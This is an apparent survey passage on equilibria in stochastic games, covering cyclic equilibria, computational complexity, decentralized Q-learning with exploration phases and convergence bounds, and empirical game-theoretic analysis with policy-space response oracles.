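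Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, run a separate no-regret algorithm in each state. A no-regret algorithm's average reward ends up about as high as that of the best single action in hindsight. Each algorithm adjusts its action probabilities using all the Q-factors it has seen so far, and the next Q-factors are averages under these probabilities instead of maxima. In experiments on games like keep-or-send, some versions converged to the stationary equilibrium. They proved convergence for single-agent problems and a few extensions, but not for these games.

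### Equilibria that follow a clock

Value iteration never settles in the keep-or-send game. Starting from zeros, its choices repeat every five updates from the second one onwards. Zinkevich and colleagues proposed treating the cycle as the answer instead of a failure. Each update adds a step to the beginning of play, so reading the choices in reverse order gives a policy that depends on the state and a five-step clock:

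| Clock | Agent 1 in state 1 | Agent 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Send |
| 4 | Send | Send |
| 5 | Send | Keep |

This is a cyclic equilibrium because neither agent gains by deviating in any state at any clock value. The margin is smallest at clock 1 in state 1, where agent 1 gets 5.19 from keeping and 5.13 from sending. Wherever play starts, it soon enters a loop in which agent 2 keeps three times and then sends, and agent 1 immediately sends play back. Agent 2 is willing to give up state 2 because agent 1 will return play there, and agent 1 is willing to do so because agent 2 will keep for the next three steps.

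Averaged over both states and all five clock positions, the payoffs are 6.356 for agent 1 and 4.575 for agent 2. Agent 1 does much better than in the stationary equilibrium, where each gets 4.667, and agent 2 does slightly worse.

Neither agent randomises here or needs to remember what the other did. They only need to agree on the time. If the state included the time, the game would have ten states, and its payoff table would contain this equilibrium as a pure one. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* notes that if the other agents' policies depend only on the state and the step count, some best reply does too, so an agent couldn't gain by using a longer memory.

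Zinkevich and colleagues prove that one version of value iteration finds a cyclic equilibrium in every two-state game of this type. In their random turn-taking games, value iteration converged 99.99% of the time to a cycle of at most 100 steps. Simultaneous games were harder, and in 26% of those with ten states and three actions, no version they tried reached a stationary equilibrium. A version that maximises the agents' total payoff reached a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of the games of that size. However, a cyclic equilibrium in a simultaneous game may need a referee who keeps track of the time step and tells each agent what to do.

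### What threats add

Memory can also raise payoffs by letting agents react to one another. In the dilemma with e = 0.3, mutual defection is the only stationary equilibrium, and it gives each agent 0. Agents with memory can do better because each can infer the other's last action from its own reward. Suppose both cooperate at the first step, and after that only if both actually cooperated at the previous step. At β = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 10 to each agent, while defecting gives 2 once and nothing afterwards. After a defection, each agent will defect whatever the other does, so defecting is the best reply from then on.

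Tit-for-tat also supports cooperation at β = 0.9, but its threat isn't credible. If agent 2 defects once by mistake, tit-for-tat has agent 1 defect in return, and the two then take turns defecting. Agent 1 would rather not retaliate, because retaliating is worth 5.79 to it from that point on, while ignoring the mistake would be worth 10.

*Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) uses tit-for-tat to explain why the best equilibria of games with mixed interests often need memory. It studies correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator privately recommends an action to each agent at every step and no agent gains by disobeying. Under a stationary policy, each state has one value per agent, but with memory the value also depends on how the agents behaved earlier. The method therefore stores, for each state, the set of payoff combinations that some equilibrium could give the agents from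 that state. It starts with sets that are too large and repeatedly removes combinations that the agents couldn't sustain given the current sets for the next states. The coordinator can then work out each recommendation during play, without writing down a plan for every possible history.

The cooperative rule above becomes stationary if the modeller uses the last joint action as the state. This replaces the two states with four and gives each agent 16 stationary deterministic policies instead of four. The payoff table then includes the cooperative equilibrium, but it grows from 16 cells to 256.

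### How hard equilibria are to compute

PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by fixed-point arguments like Fink's. The hardest problems in the class are called PPAD-complete, and no known method solves them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-agent payoff table is PPAD-complete.

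*The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proves that computing a stationary Nash equilibrium of a discounted game is also in PPAD, so in this sense adding states to a game doesn't make the problem harder. The paper also shows that the problem doesn't become easy when players take turns, although it does under some reward structures.

Adding states makes coarse correlated equilibria harder to find. In a one-shot table, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. In the stationary version for stochastic games, a referee draws a joint action at each visit from a distribution that depends only on the state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that finding even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard with two agents who take turns and β = 1/2. When agents take turns, the referee has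 nothing to coordinate, so the equilibrium is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium. The proof builds games in which the probability of choosing one of two actions in a state represents a number, and the agents' incentives make these numbers satisfy the constraints of a circuit.

Hansen and Nie showed that in turn-taking games with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, even finding a joint policy from which neither agent can gain more than about 0.0006 is PPAD-hard. With four agents, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, which can be difficult because the two can be extremely close.

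Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that the stationary problem remains PPAD-complete when one agent controls every transition and both agents affect the rewards, even with two actions each. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from agents taking turns to control the transitions.

In the same games, the problem becomes easy if the referee draws a whole joint policy once, before play. Farina and colleagues point out that no-regret learning then efficiently finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of the payoff table over stationary policies. This works because the controlling agent's policy alone determines how often play visits each state. The drawback, as with a single draw in matching pennies, is that actions at different visits are linked, so the referee's rule isn't stationary.

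The problem is also easier if the referee's rule may depend on the step number. One can then cut the game off after enough steps for discounting to make the rest negligible, and work backwards from the last step. This gives an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, but not necessarily a good one. Gan and Majumdar consider a game that continues as long as both players cooperate and ends when either defects. With the dilemma's rewards and β = 2/3, cooperating for ever is worth 3 and defecting is worth 2, so cooperation is an equilibrium. If the game stops after a fixed number of steps, however many, both players defect at the last step, so they have no reason to cooperate at the step before, and so on back to the start.

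Finding the best equilibrium is harder than finding any equilibrium. Finding an optimal stationary correlated equilibrium is NP-hard. Gan and Majumdar show that even if policies can use memory, getting within a constant factor of the optimum is NP-hard when agents must have no incentive to disobey their recommended actions. If each agent may gain up to a small amount δ by disobeying, their method gets within ε of the best exact equilibrium. For a fixed number of agents, its running time is polynomial in the size of the game, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − β).

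Ordinary payoff tables have a similar problem. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a symmetric two-agent table has a Nash equilibrium with at least a given total payoff. The meta-game's table is already exponentially large, and a search for its best mixed equilibrium would face this difficulty as well. The best pure equilibrium is easier to find, because one can check every cell.

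Conitzer and Sandholm also show that deciding whether a stochastic game has a pure equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In their games, players never see the state, the other player's actions or their own rewards, so a pure strategy is an endless fixed sequence of actions, and the result is not about the payoff table over stationary deterministic policies. In the proof, the players' actions give truth values for a logical formula that repeats for ever, and either player can profit by pointing out a clause that the other's values leave unsatisfied. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when some endless assignment satisfies every clause.

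A stationary deterministic policy is much shorter because it lists only one action per state. Given a joint policy, one can compare each agent's policy with its best reply in polynomial time. Deciding whether the payoff table has a pure equilibrium is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Ummels and Wojtczak (2009), in *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, found the same pattern in games where players win or lose instead of collecting discounted rewards. Deciding whether an equilibrium has payoffs in a given range is typically in NP for pure stationary policies and in PSPACE for randomised stationary ones. For unrestricted policies, there may be no algorithm that can decide this.

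## Learning best replies without knowing the game

To compute a best reply, an agent needs the game's rewards, its transition probabilities and the other agents' policies. Arslan and Yüksel show that agents who see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards can still reach a pure equilibrium in any weakly acyclic game. This works if all the agents hold their policies fixed for long stretches and learn from experience during each stretch.

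### Estimating Q-factors from experience

In Q-learning, an agent stores one number for each state and action, its current estimate of the Q-factor. Suppose it takes action a in state x, receives reward r and arrives in state x′. It then changes only the entry for x and a:

new Q(x, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, a) + α × [r + β × max_b Q(x′, b)].

The term in square brackets is a new estimate based on one step of experience. The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the new estimate counts relative to the old one.

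In the prisoner's dilemma with a state, with e = 0.1 and β = 0.9, an agent facing an opponent that reciprocates starts with all its estimates at zero. It cooperates in state 1, receives 1 and stays in state 1. The step size at the first visit is 1, so its estimate for cooperating in state 1 becomes 1. If the same thing happens at the second visit, with a step size of 1/2, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and the stored one becomes 1.45. The estimate approaches the true value of 6.786 as repeated updates pass later rewards back one step at a time.

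If the other agents' policies are fixed, the estimates converge to the true Q-factors under two conditions. First, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, so it has to take a random action now and then. Second, its step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the agent can overcome any bad starting estimate, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that random noise averages out. Step sizes of 1/n at the nth visit meet both requirements on the sums.

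The agent's own random actions don't bias its estimates, because the update uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. The other agents' random actions do affect the estimates, because they change the rewards and transitions the agent experiences.

### Why learners can chase one another

When all agents learn at once, each estimates Q-factors that change with the others' policies. Even two agents that share a reward can fail to coordinate. Suppose they receive 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise, in a game with one state and β = 0. Both always take the action with the higher estimate and use a step size of 1/2. Agent 1's estimates start at 0.6 for action A and 0.5 for action B, and agent 2's are the reverse. Their actions differ, so both receive 0 and halve the estimate for the action they took, to 0.3. Each now prefers its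 other action, so they differ again. This repeats as the estimates shrink, so their actions never match.

One random action would end this deadlock, because the agents would match by accident and learn from it. But randomness isn't always enough. Arslan and Yüksel cite a proof that Q-learners can keep oscillating in a one-shot game devised by Shapley.

The same line of work connects Q-learning in one-shot games to fictitious play, in which each agent replies to the average frequencies of the others' past actions. Because of this connection, Q-learning converges for two agents whose interests are either opposed or shared. But fictitious play without random actions fails to converge in some coordination games, so Arslan and Yüksel thought plain Q-learning was unlikely to converge in all weakly acyclic games, even with two agents.

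### Holding policies fixed

Their Algorithm 1 divides play into exploration phases. Each agent has a baseline policy, which is stationary and deterministic, and keeps it for a whole phase of T steps:

1. At each step, the agent follows its baseline policy with probability 1 − ρ. With probability ρ it picks one of its actions at random, all equally likely. It updates its Q-factor estimates after every step.
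2. At the end of the phase, it lists the policies that look like best replies. A policy is on the list if, in every state, the estimate for its action is within a tolerance δ of the highest estimate.
3. If its baseline policy is on the list, it keeps that policy.
4. If not, it still keeps the policy with probability λ. With probability 1 − λ it switches to a policy drawn at random from the list.
5. It may reset its estimates to any values in a bounded range, and the next phase begins.

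Steps 3 and 4 are the best reply process with inertia, with learned best replies in place of computed ones.

The agent can draw a policy from its list without writing the list down, by picking one of the actions within the tolerance separately in each state. With ten states and four actions in each, it stores 40 estimates, although there are 1,048,576 policies.

In *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023) trace the idea of holding policies fixed for long stretches to regret testing, which Foster and Young proposed in 2006 for repeated one-shot games. In games with several states, the agent also needs these stretches because it must learn which state an action leads to, not only its immediate reward.

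### When the algorithm converges

Theorem 1 requires that the game is weakly acyclic and that, from any state, some sequence of joint actions can lead to any other. The tolerance δ must be positive and less than δ̄, the smallest nonzero gap between two Q-factors of the same agent in the same state, with the other agents' deterministic joint policy held fixed. This minimum is taken over all agents, states and such policies. The probability ρ of a random action must be positive but below a bound that depends on the game and on δ.

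Under these conditions, the theorem gives three results:

- For any ε above zero, if every phase is long enough, the probability that the baseline policies form an equilibrium is at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late phase.
- If the phase lengths grow without limit, this probability tends to 1.
- If they grow fast enough, the agents settle on one equilibrium and stay there, with probability one.

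The first result allows the agents to leave an equilibrium occasionally, because with phases of fixed length an unlucky run of experience can always mislead an agent.

The proof first compares the learned Q-factors with the true ones. During a phase, each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so Q-learning converges. There are finitely many joint policies and starting states, so a single phase length can be made long enough for all of them. The others' random actions shift the Q-factors, but the limit on ρ keeps this shift small.

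If each estimate is off by less than δ/2 and less than (δ̄ − δ)/2, a best action looks worse than the top estimate by less than δ, so it stays within the tolerance. Any other action is truly worse by at least δ̄, so it looks worse by more than δ and drops out. The agent's list is then exactly its set of best replies, and the update is the same as in the ideal process.

The rest of the proof weighs errors against progress. Let L and p be the same as for the ideal process, which gets from any joint policy to an equilibrium within L updates with probability at least p, and let η be the probability of at least one wrong list during L phases. From an equilibrium, the agents stay with probability at least 1 − η. From anywhere else, they reach one with probability at least (1 − η)p. Over a long run, the probability of being at an equilibrium then approaches or exceeds

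(1 − η)p / (η + (1 − η)p).

In the dilemma with λ = 1/2, p is 9/16, so η = 0.01 guarantees at least 98.2%. In a game where p is 0.01, the same η guarantees only about 50%. Games with longer paths to equilibrium therefore need more reliable learning in each phase.

The third result requires the phases to lengthen quickly enough that the error probabilities have a finite sum. With probability one, the agents then make only finitely many errors, and after the last one they follow the ideal process.

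Arslan and Yüksel also give a second algorithm, for games that are weakly acyclic under better replies, a strictly larger class. In each phase, the agent estimates the Q-factors of its baseline policy and a randomly chosen alternative, and switches with some inertia if the alternative looks better. It can therefore leave some cycles of best replies that would trap Algorithm 1. The second algorithm needs another table of estimates, and it takes many more phases because it tests only one alternative per phase.

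### Setting the parameters

The best tolerance δ depends on δ̄. In the dilemma with e = 0.1 and β = 0.9, δ̄ is 1, so the best δ is 0.5, which allows the largest errors, up to 0.25. At β = 0.65, just above the threshold for cooperation, δ̄ is 0.083, the gap between cooperating and defecting against a reciprocating partner. The best tolerance is then about 0.04, and errors must stay below about 0.02.

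If the tolerance δ is too high, agents stop improving too soon. Suppose δ is 1.2 in the dilemma at β = 0.9 and both agents always cooperate. For each agent, cooperating has a Q-factor of 19 and defecting has 20. The difference is less than δ, so both keep cooperating. Yet either agent could raise its payoff from 10 to 20 by always defecting while the other cooperates. The Q-factors differ by only 1 because they are calculated for optimal play from the next step on, whereas an agent that always cooperates gives up 1 at every step.

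If the tolerance δ is too low, an agent with two equally good policies may keep switching between them, because noise makes first one and then the other look better. These switches can pull the other agents away from an equilibrium. The dilemma has no such ties, so δ can be zero if the estimates are accurate enough.

If the probability of random actions, ρ, is too small for the phase length, an agent's estimates for rarely tried actions barely move from their starting values. If ρ is too large, agents learn best replies to a noisy version of the others' policies. With two actions, an agent takes the action that is not in its baseline policy with probability ρ/2 at each step. In a phase of 1,000 steps, that is about 50 times at ρ = 0.1 and about ten times at ρ = 0.02.

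In the dilemma, ρ = 0.02 shifts the Q-factors by at most 0.23, which is within the proof's limit of 0.25. At ρ = 0.1 the largest shift is about 1, but every best reply stays the same, so the limit is stricter than necessary for this game. Above ρ ≈ 0.22, the best replies change because a reciprocating partner makes so many random moves that defecting in state 1 becomes more profitable than cooperating. Learners with a small tolerance would then abandon mutual reciprocation, even though it is an equilibrium of the game without random actions. Computing or estimating the best replies again with ρ halved can detect this problem.

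Too much inertia slows learning because every policy revision takes a whole phase. If both agents in the dilemma start by always cooperating and phases last 1,000 steps, they need about 2,700 steps on average to reach mutual defection with inertia λ = 0.5, and 14,700 with λ = 0.9. If two agents repeatedly switch policies at the same time, they have too little inertia.

The phase length T matters most. When it is too short, agents keep changing policies even after reaching an equilibrium. Doubling T should reduce these changes. If it doesn't, the game may have no pure equilibrium, or the agents may be in a cycle that best replies can't leave.

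### What the simulation found

Arslan and Yüksel tested the algorithm on their version of the dilemma, with ρ = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and step sizes of 1/n^0.51. They set δ to zero, which the theorem does not allow, and carried the estimates over from phase to phase. For each phase length, they started from all 16 joint policies and made 1,000 policy updates from each. They ran the ideal process, with exact best replies, alongside:

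| Steps per phase | Updates at an equilibrium | Updates at which the learned and ideal policies agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 25 | 52.7% | 34.1% |
| 50 | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 92.8% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 68.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97.1% |

Phases of ten steps are too short for an agent to learn much, because in about 60% of them the agent never tries the action that its baseline policy avoids. A phase of 100 steps contains about five such trials, spread over two states, and that was enough to keep the agents at an equilibrium more than 90% of the time.

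The first column can't rise much above 99.8%, because even the ideal process needs about two updates on average, or 0.2% of the run, to reach an equilibrium from a random start. With phases of 10,000 steps or more, the learners therefore match the ideal process by this measure.

The second column doesn't fit the game as printed. With an error probability of 0.3, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If the learned and ideal processes both spend 99.8% of their time there, they must agree at least 99.5% of the time, but they agreed only 77.3% of the time at 10,000 steps. The figures would make sense if the game had two equilibria and the two processes sometimes settled in different ones. Arslan and Yüksel therefore probably ran the simulation with different parameters from those they printed, perhaps a smaller error probability. In that case, some of the learners may have learned to cooperate.

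### How many steps a guarantee needs

Theorem 1 says that long enough phases exist but doesn't say how long they are. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, supply a bound for the same algorithm. They add the assumption that, under any of the policies the agents use, the state doesn't follow a fixed rhythm. A phase is then long enough if

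T ≥ (c/μ) × [1/((1 − β)⁵ε²) + t/(1 − β)] × logarithmic factors.

Here c is an unspecified constant, β is the largest discount factor, and μ is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair. The time t is roughly the number of steps until the starting state stops mattering. The accuracy ε is one sixteenth of δ̄, unless the horizon is so short that a smaller limit applies.

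Because of the fifth power, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first term in the square brackets by 100,000, not counting any change in δ̄.

For the dilemma at β = 0.9, Gao and colleagues' formula for ρ gives 0.0027, so the rarest state-action pair occurs in about 1.4 of every 10,000 steps. Their bound is then about 2 × 10¹¹ steps per phase, leaving out the constant and the logarithms, but Arslan and Yüksel's learners did well with 1,000. Gao and colleagues also bound the number of phases, at about 2.3 million for a 95% chance of equilibrium in the dilemma with λ = 1/2. The ideal process needs at most six updates for the same chance. One reason for the difference is that the formula for the number of phases puts the chance of reaching an equilibrium in two updates at 1/256, but the actual chance is at least 9/16.

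These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so they are of little use for choosing T, but they show what makes the bound large. When Gao and colleagues replace μ and t with quantities read from the rules of the game, the bound contains the factor (A/ρ)^(NH+1), where A is the largest number of actions, N is the number of agents and H is the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. With four actions, ρ = 0.1 and H = 1, each extra agent multiplies this factor by 40. Although no agent tracks the others' actions, the bound still grows exponentially with the number of agents, because reaching some states may require all of them to make the right random move at once.

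The conference paper *Sample Complexity of Decentralized Tabular Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) analyzes agents that store their Q-factors in tables. The longer 2021 version also covers agents that approximate their Q-factors by a weighted sum of a few features. These agents converge to a joint policy in which each agent's policy is a best reply according to its approximate Q-factors, but this joint policy may not be an equilibrium of the game itself.

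Gao and colleagues tested the tabular version on a three-by-three grid. One agent moves a shared marker vertically, the other moves it horizontally, and both lose 1 per step until the marker reaches a particular corner. Each agent has 1,728 policies, which makes almost three million joint policies. With phases of 200 steps, all 50 runs visited an equilibrium at least once within 20 updates. Some equilibria of this game are bad. If one agent always moves away from the corner, the other can't bring the marker there alone, so both always moving away is an equilibrium. With their discount factor of 0.75, each agent then loses a discounted total of 4, compared with 1.75 under the best joint policy when the marker starts in the farthest cell.

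### Agents on different schedules

Algorithm 1 requires all agents to start and end their phases together. Otherwise, one agent may switch policies during another's phase, which makes the second agent's estimates mix data from two different environments. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that a constant step size fixes this problem.

With step sizes of 1/n, an agent that has visited a state and action 1,000 times before the switch needs another 1,000 visits for the new data to carry half the weight. With a constant step size of 0.08, the old data carry less than 2% of the weight after 50 visits, but the estimates never stop fluctuating, because the latest experience always has the same weight. The step size must therefore be small, and the phases long enough for the agent to forget old data at that step size.

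In their version, each agent chooses its own phase lengths, all between T and RT for some fixed ratio R. The upper limit prevents one agent from revising its policy so often that another never gets an undisturbed stretch. Inertia also matters more, because with it the other agents may keep their policies while one makes the right change. For weakly acyclic games, they prove that the probability of being at an equilibrium eventually stays above 1 − ε if the step sizes are small enough and T is large enough for the chosen step sizes and R. This corresponds to the first part of Theorem 1. They do not prove that the agents settle permanently.

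They simulated a game with two agents, two states and a discount factor of 0.8. The stage costs always reward matching actions, but in the high-cost state, choosing different actions makes a move to the low-cost state more likely. In equilibrium, the agents match in the low-cost state and differ in the other. Four of the 16 joint policies satisfy this. Phases lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 steps, chosen at random for each agent, with ρ = 0.05, λ = 0.2, δ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.08. The share of 500 trials at an equilibrium developed as follows:

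| Step | Trials at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% |
| 10,000 | 62.0% |
| 20,000 | 72.8% |
| 30,000 | 97.4% |
| 40,000 | 98.4% |

After that, the share stayed above 98%. The proof guarantees far less. For these settings, its lower bound on the chance of moving from a bad joint policy to an equilibrium within two rounds of updates is about 7 in a trillion, because the bound multiplies the chances that every agent does exactly the right thing at every opportunity.

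### Reaching the best equilibrium of a team

Agents on a team can settle on an equilibrium that is far worse than the best one. Distributed Q-learning, an early method, deals with this by making agents optimistic. Each agent raises its estimate of an action's value after a good result but never lowers it after a bad one, assuming that a teammate's experimenting caused it. This finds the best joint policy if rewards and transitions involve no chance. It does badly in games with random outcomes, because agents mistake lucky results for evidence of a good action.

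In their work on teams, Yongacoglu and colleagues keep the exploration phases but change how agents choose policies between them. At the end of each phase, every agent computes a score by adding up the estimated Q-factors of its own policy over all states. It then sets its aspiration slightly below its best score from a fixed number of recent phases. An agent that meets its aspiration mostly follows the usual best reply rule, but picks a random policy with a small probability γ. An agent that falls short picks a random policy with a much larger probability κ.

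The score works because in common interest games, which include all team games, every agent's score is strictly higher at a best joint policy than at any other. Agents that have found a best joint policy are dissatisfied with any other for as long as they remember the best one. In the one-state team game where matching on action 2 is worth 20a more than matching on action 1 at β = 0.9, agents that return to action 1 fall short of their aspirations and start exploring again.

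An idealised version of the process spends at least a fraction

1 − G/(G + K)

of its time at a best joint policy. G is the sum of the agents' values of γ, and K is the product, over agents, of κ divided by the agent's number of policies. With two agents, two policies each, κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.001, the fraction is at least 97%. With ten states and four actions, K falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹³, and the same guarantee would require γ of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The agents would also need trillions of phases to find the best joint policy by random search alone. Best replies may speed this up in practice, but the guarantee doesn't rely on them.

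The full algorithm, which uses learned scores, reaches a best joint policy with high probability in common interest games. With a suitable rule for dissatisfied agents, it also leads to an equilibrium in other weakly acyclic games. The agents settle with probability one if they use fixed aspiration levels that separate the best joint policies from all others, but choosing such levels requires knowing the game.

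None of this makes agents cooperate in the dilemma, which isn't a common interest game. Each agent gets its highest payoff, 20, when it always defects and the other always cooperates, so no joint policy is best for both.

### Continuous states

Many systems have states such as positions or prices that vary continuously, so an agent can't store one estimate per state. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (Altabaa, Yongacoglu and Yüksel, 2023), each agent divides the states into a finite number of bins and runs Algorithm 1 as if each bin were a state. The agents can use different bins. The method requires that transition probabilities and rewards change continuously with the state, and that play keep returning to every bin.

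An agent's estimates then provably converge to the Q-factors of a finite approximation of its problem. With fine enough bins, the resulting policy is nearly optimal against the others' current policies. This guarantee covers each agent's reply, but not the joint policy the agents eventually reach. Convergence to a stationary equilibrium can't be guaranteed in general in this setting, because Levy's counterexamples have no such equilibrium.

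Altabaa and colleagues also calculate how likely the agents are to reach each equilibrium, for any number of states and any game where the update rule eventually leads to an equilibrium. They treat the joint policies as states of a Markov chain. Let S contain the probabilities of moving between joint policies that are not equilibria, and R the probabilities of moving from them to equilibria. The probabilities of ending at each equilibrium are then (I − S)⁻¹R, and the row sums of (I − S)⁻¹ are the expected numbers of updates needed to reach one. For the dilemma with e = 0.1, β = 0.9 and λ = 1/2, starting from a random joint policy, this again gives a 25% chance of cooperation and an average of 2.1 updates. Learning agents come as close as desired to these figures over any fixed number of phases if the phases are long enough.

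The formula requires knowing the best replies for every joint policy, so a learning agent can't use it. But a designer who knows the game can use it to choose inertia or starting policies that make a good equilibrium more likely.

### Games without a pure equilibrium

In the keep-or-send game at β = 3/4, learners with accurate estimates follow the best reply cycle forever, and longer phases make them follow it more closely. According to Yongacoglu and colleagues, variants of the algorithm drive play in any game to a smallest set of joint policies that is closed under best replies, including those in which several agents switch at once. In the keep-or-send game, that set contains all four joint policies, so the guarantee rules none of them out.

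Two agents with opposed interests usually have to randomise, so they need a different method. *Decentralized Q-learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Sayin and colleagues, 2021) presents one. Each agent again sees only the state and its own actions and rewards, but it updates its estimates of state values much more slowly than its estimates for actions. While the state values barely move, the agents are in effect playing a fixed one-shot game in each state, and Q-learning with random actions converges in one-shot games between two agents with opposed interests. Gao and colleagues describe the result as asymptotic, meaning that the method converges in the limit but the number of steps has no proven bound. They credit Daskalakis and colleagues with a bound for a different method in the same class of games, in which both agents adjust randomised policies directly and one must adjust more slowly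 than the other.

For games with mixed interests and any number of agents, Gao and colleagues list several results on V-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each state but not of each action. The results include bounds on the number of steps, but only for games that last a fixed number of steps. The agents converge to correlated or coarse correlated equilibria, so their individual policies need not form a Nash equilibrium.

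## Estimating a payoff table too large to compute

A game with two agents, ten states and four actions per agent has a payoff table of about 1.1 trillion cells. Researchers often can't calculate even one cell exactly, because they only have a simulator that plays given policies against one another and returns noisy payoffs. They usually choose or train a few policies for each agent, simulate every combination, and analyse the resulting small table.

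### A small table from simulated play

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey two decades of this approach in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* and call the small table an empirical game. Many papers also call it the meta-game, but Yan and colleagues use that word for the table over all stationary deterministic policies. An equilibrium of the small table may not be an equilibrium of the large one.

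In an example from Wellman and colleagues, three bidders compete for three items sold one after another. Each bids a fixed share, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, of what the next item would add to its winnings. The table has 27 cells, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only ten distinct combinations need simulating. In the table estimated from 10,000 simulations of each, the only pure equilibrium is for every bidder to use 0.3. Each then earns 51.5, and one that switched alone to 0.5 would earn 44.2.

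This equilibrium disappears with five bidders. The survey's figures then give each bidder 37.6 if all bid 0.3, but 39.2 to one that switches to 0.5. The lowest share in the set is 0.3, so the table also can't show whether bidding 0.2 would give a higher payoff.

An empirical game can also be incomplete. To check one pure equilibrium, an analyst needs only its cell and the cells reached when a single agent switches strategy. Some analysts fit a model to the simulated cells and use it to predict the rest. Wellman and colleagues estimated the payoff of bidding 0.4 against two bidders at 0.3 by averaging neighbouring cells and got 47.85, while simulation gave 50.48.

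### Policy-space response oracles

Early studies used policies that people had written by hand. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the table grow by training new ones. Their method, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, is a loop:

1. Start with one policy per agent, which picks actions uniformly at random, and estimate the payoffs by simulation.
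2. Solve the table. The solution gives each agent a probability for each of its policies.
3. For each agent, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. In every training episode, the other agents draw their policies from the solution and keep them until the episode ends.
4. Add the new policies to the table, simulate the missing cells, and return to step 2.

The loop can use almost any rule to solve the table, and several older methods are special cases. If the solution is an equilibrium of a two-agent table, the loop is the double oracle algorithm. If it gives equal weight to all earlier policies, the loop is fictitious play. If it puts all the weight on the latest policy, each agent responds only to the others' latest policies.

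If no agent can find a policy in step 3 that earns more than its present payoff, and the training finds true best replies, the solution is also an equilibrium of the full table. This can happen long before the table is full, but not always. In the keep-or-send game at β = 3/4, double oracle starts from "both keep", adds "send" for agent 1 and then for agent 2, and by then has listed every policy in the game.

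The loop can also stop before it finds a good equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with a state (e = 0.1, β = 0.9), the best reply to a random opponent is DD, always defecting. Once both agents have added DD, both playing DD is the only equilibrium of the small table. DD is also the best reply to itself, so the loop ends with a payoff of 0 each. Both agents would get 5 if they reciprocated by playing CD, but CD is a best reply only to an opponent that reacts to the state, and neither the random policy nor DD does.

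Lanctot and colleagues warn that replies to an exact equilibrium overfit to that equilibrium, so they keep a minimum probability on every policy in the table. This minimum doesn't help here, because DD is the best reply to every mixture of DD and random play. For the loop to find cooperation, the modeller has to put a policy such as CD into the starting set.

The table still grows quickly with the number of agents. With five agents and ten policies each, it has 100,000 cells, and one more policy per agent adds 61,051. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels at once and never stores the table. It is less exact, because each process works with slightly outdated copies of the others' policies.

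PSRO remains the standard starting point. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) uses it with an empirical game in the form of a tree, which preserves the order of moves and permits stricter equilibrium concepts than a table does. Other work aims to make the loop more efficient. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) is about training replies from less experience, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) is about removing the game simulations. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write the new policies as program code, which people can read. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) is limited to two agents with opposed interests. All equilibria of such a game give each agent the same payoff, so the loop can't stop at a worse one,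 as it can in the dilemma.

### How many plays a cell needs

A simulated play of a discounted game has to stop after a finite number of steps. In the dilemma at β = 0.9, the discounted rewards after step 73 total less than 0.01, so 73 steps are enough for most purposes, and the larger error comes from random variation between plays.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in an estimated payoff. If payoffs lie in a range of width R, the average of n independent plays is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²/R²). Halving ε while keeping the same probability bound therefore takes four times as many plays.

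They also prove that if every estimate is within ε of the true payoff, an equilibrium of the estimated table is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true one, where no agent can gain more than 2ε by switching policies. The factor is 2 because the estimates may be ε too high for an agent's current policy and ε too low for the alternative.

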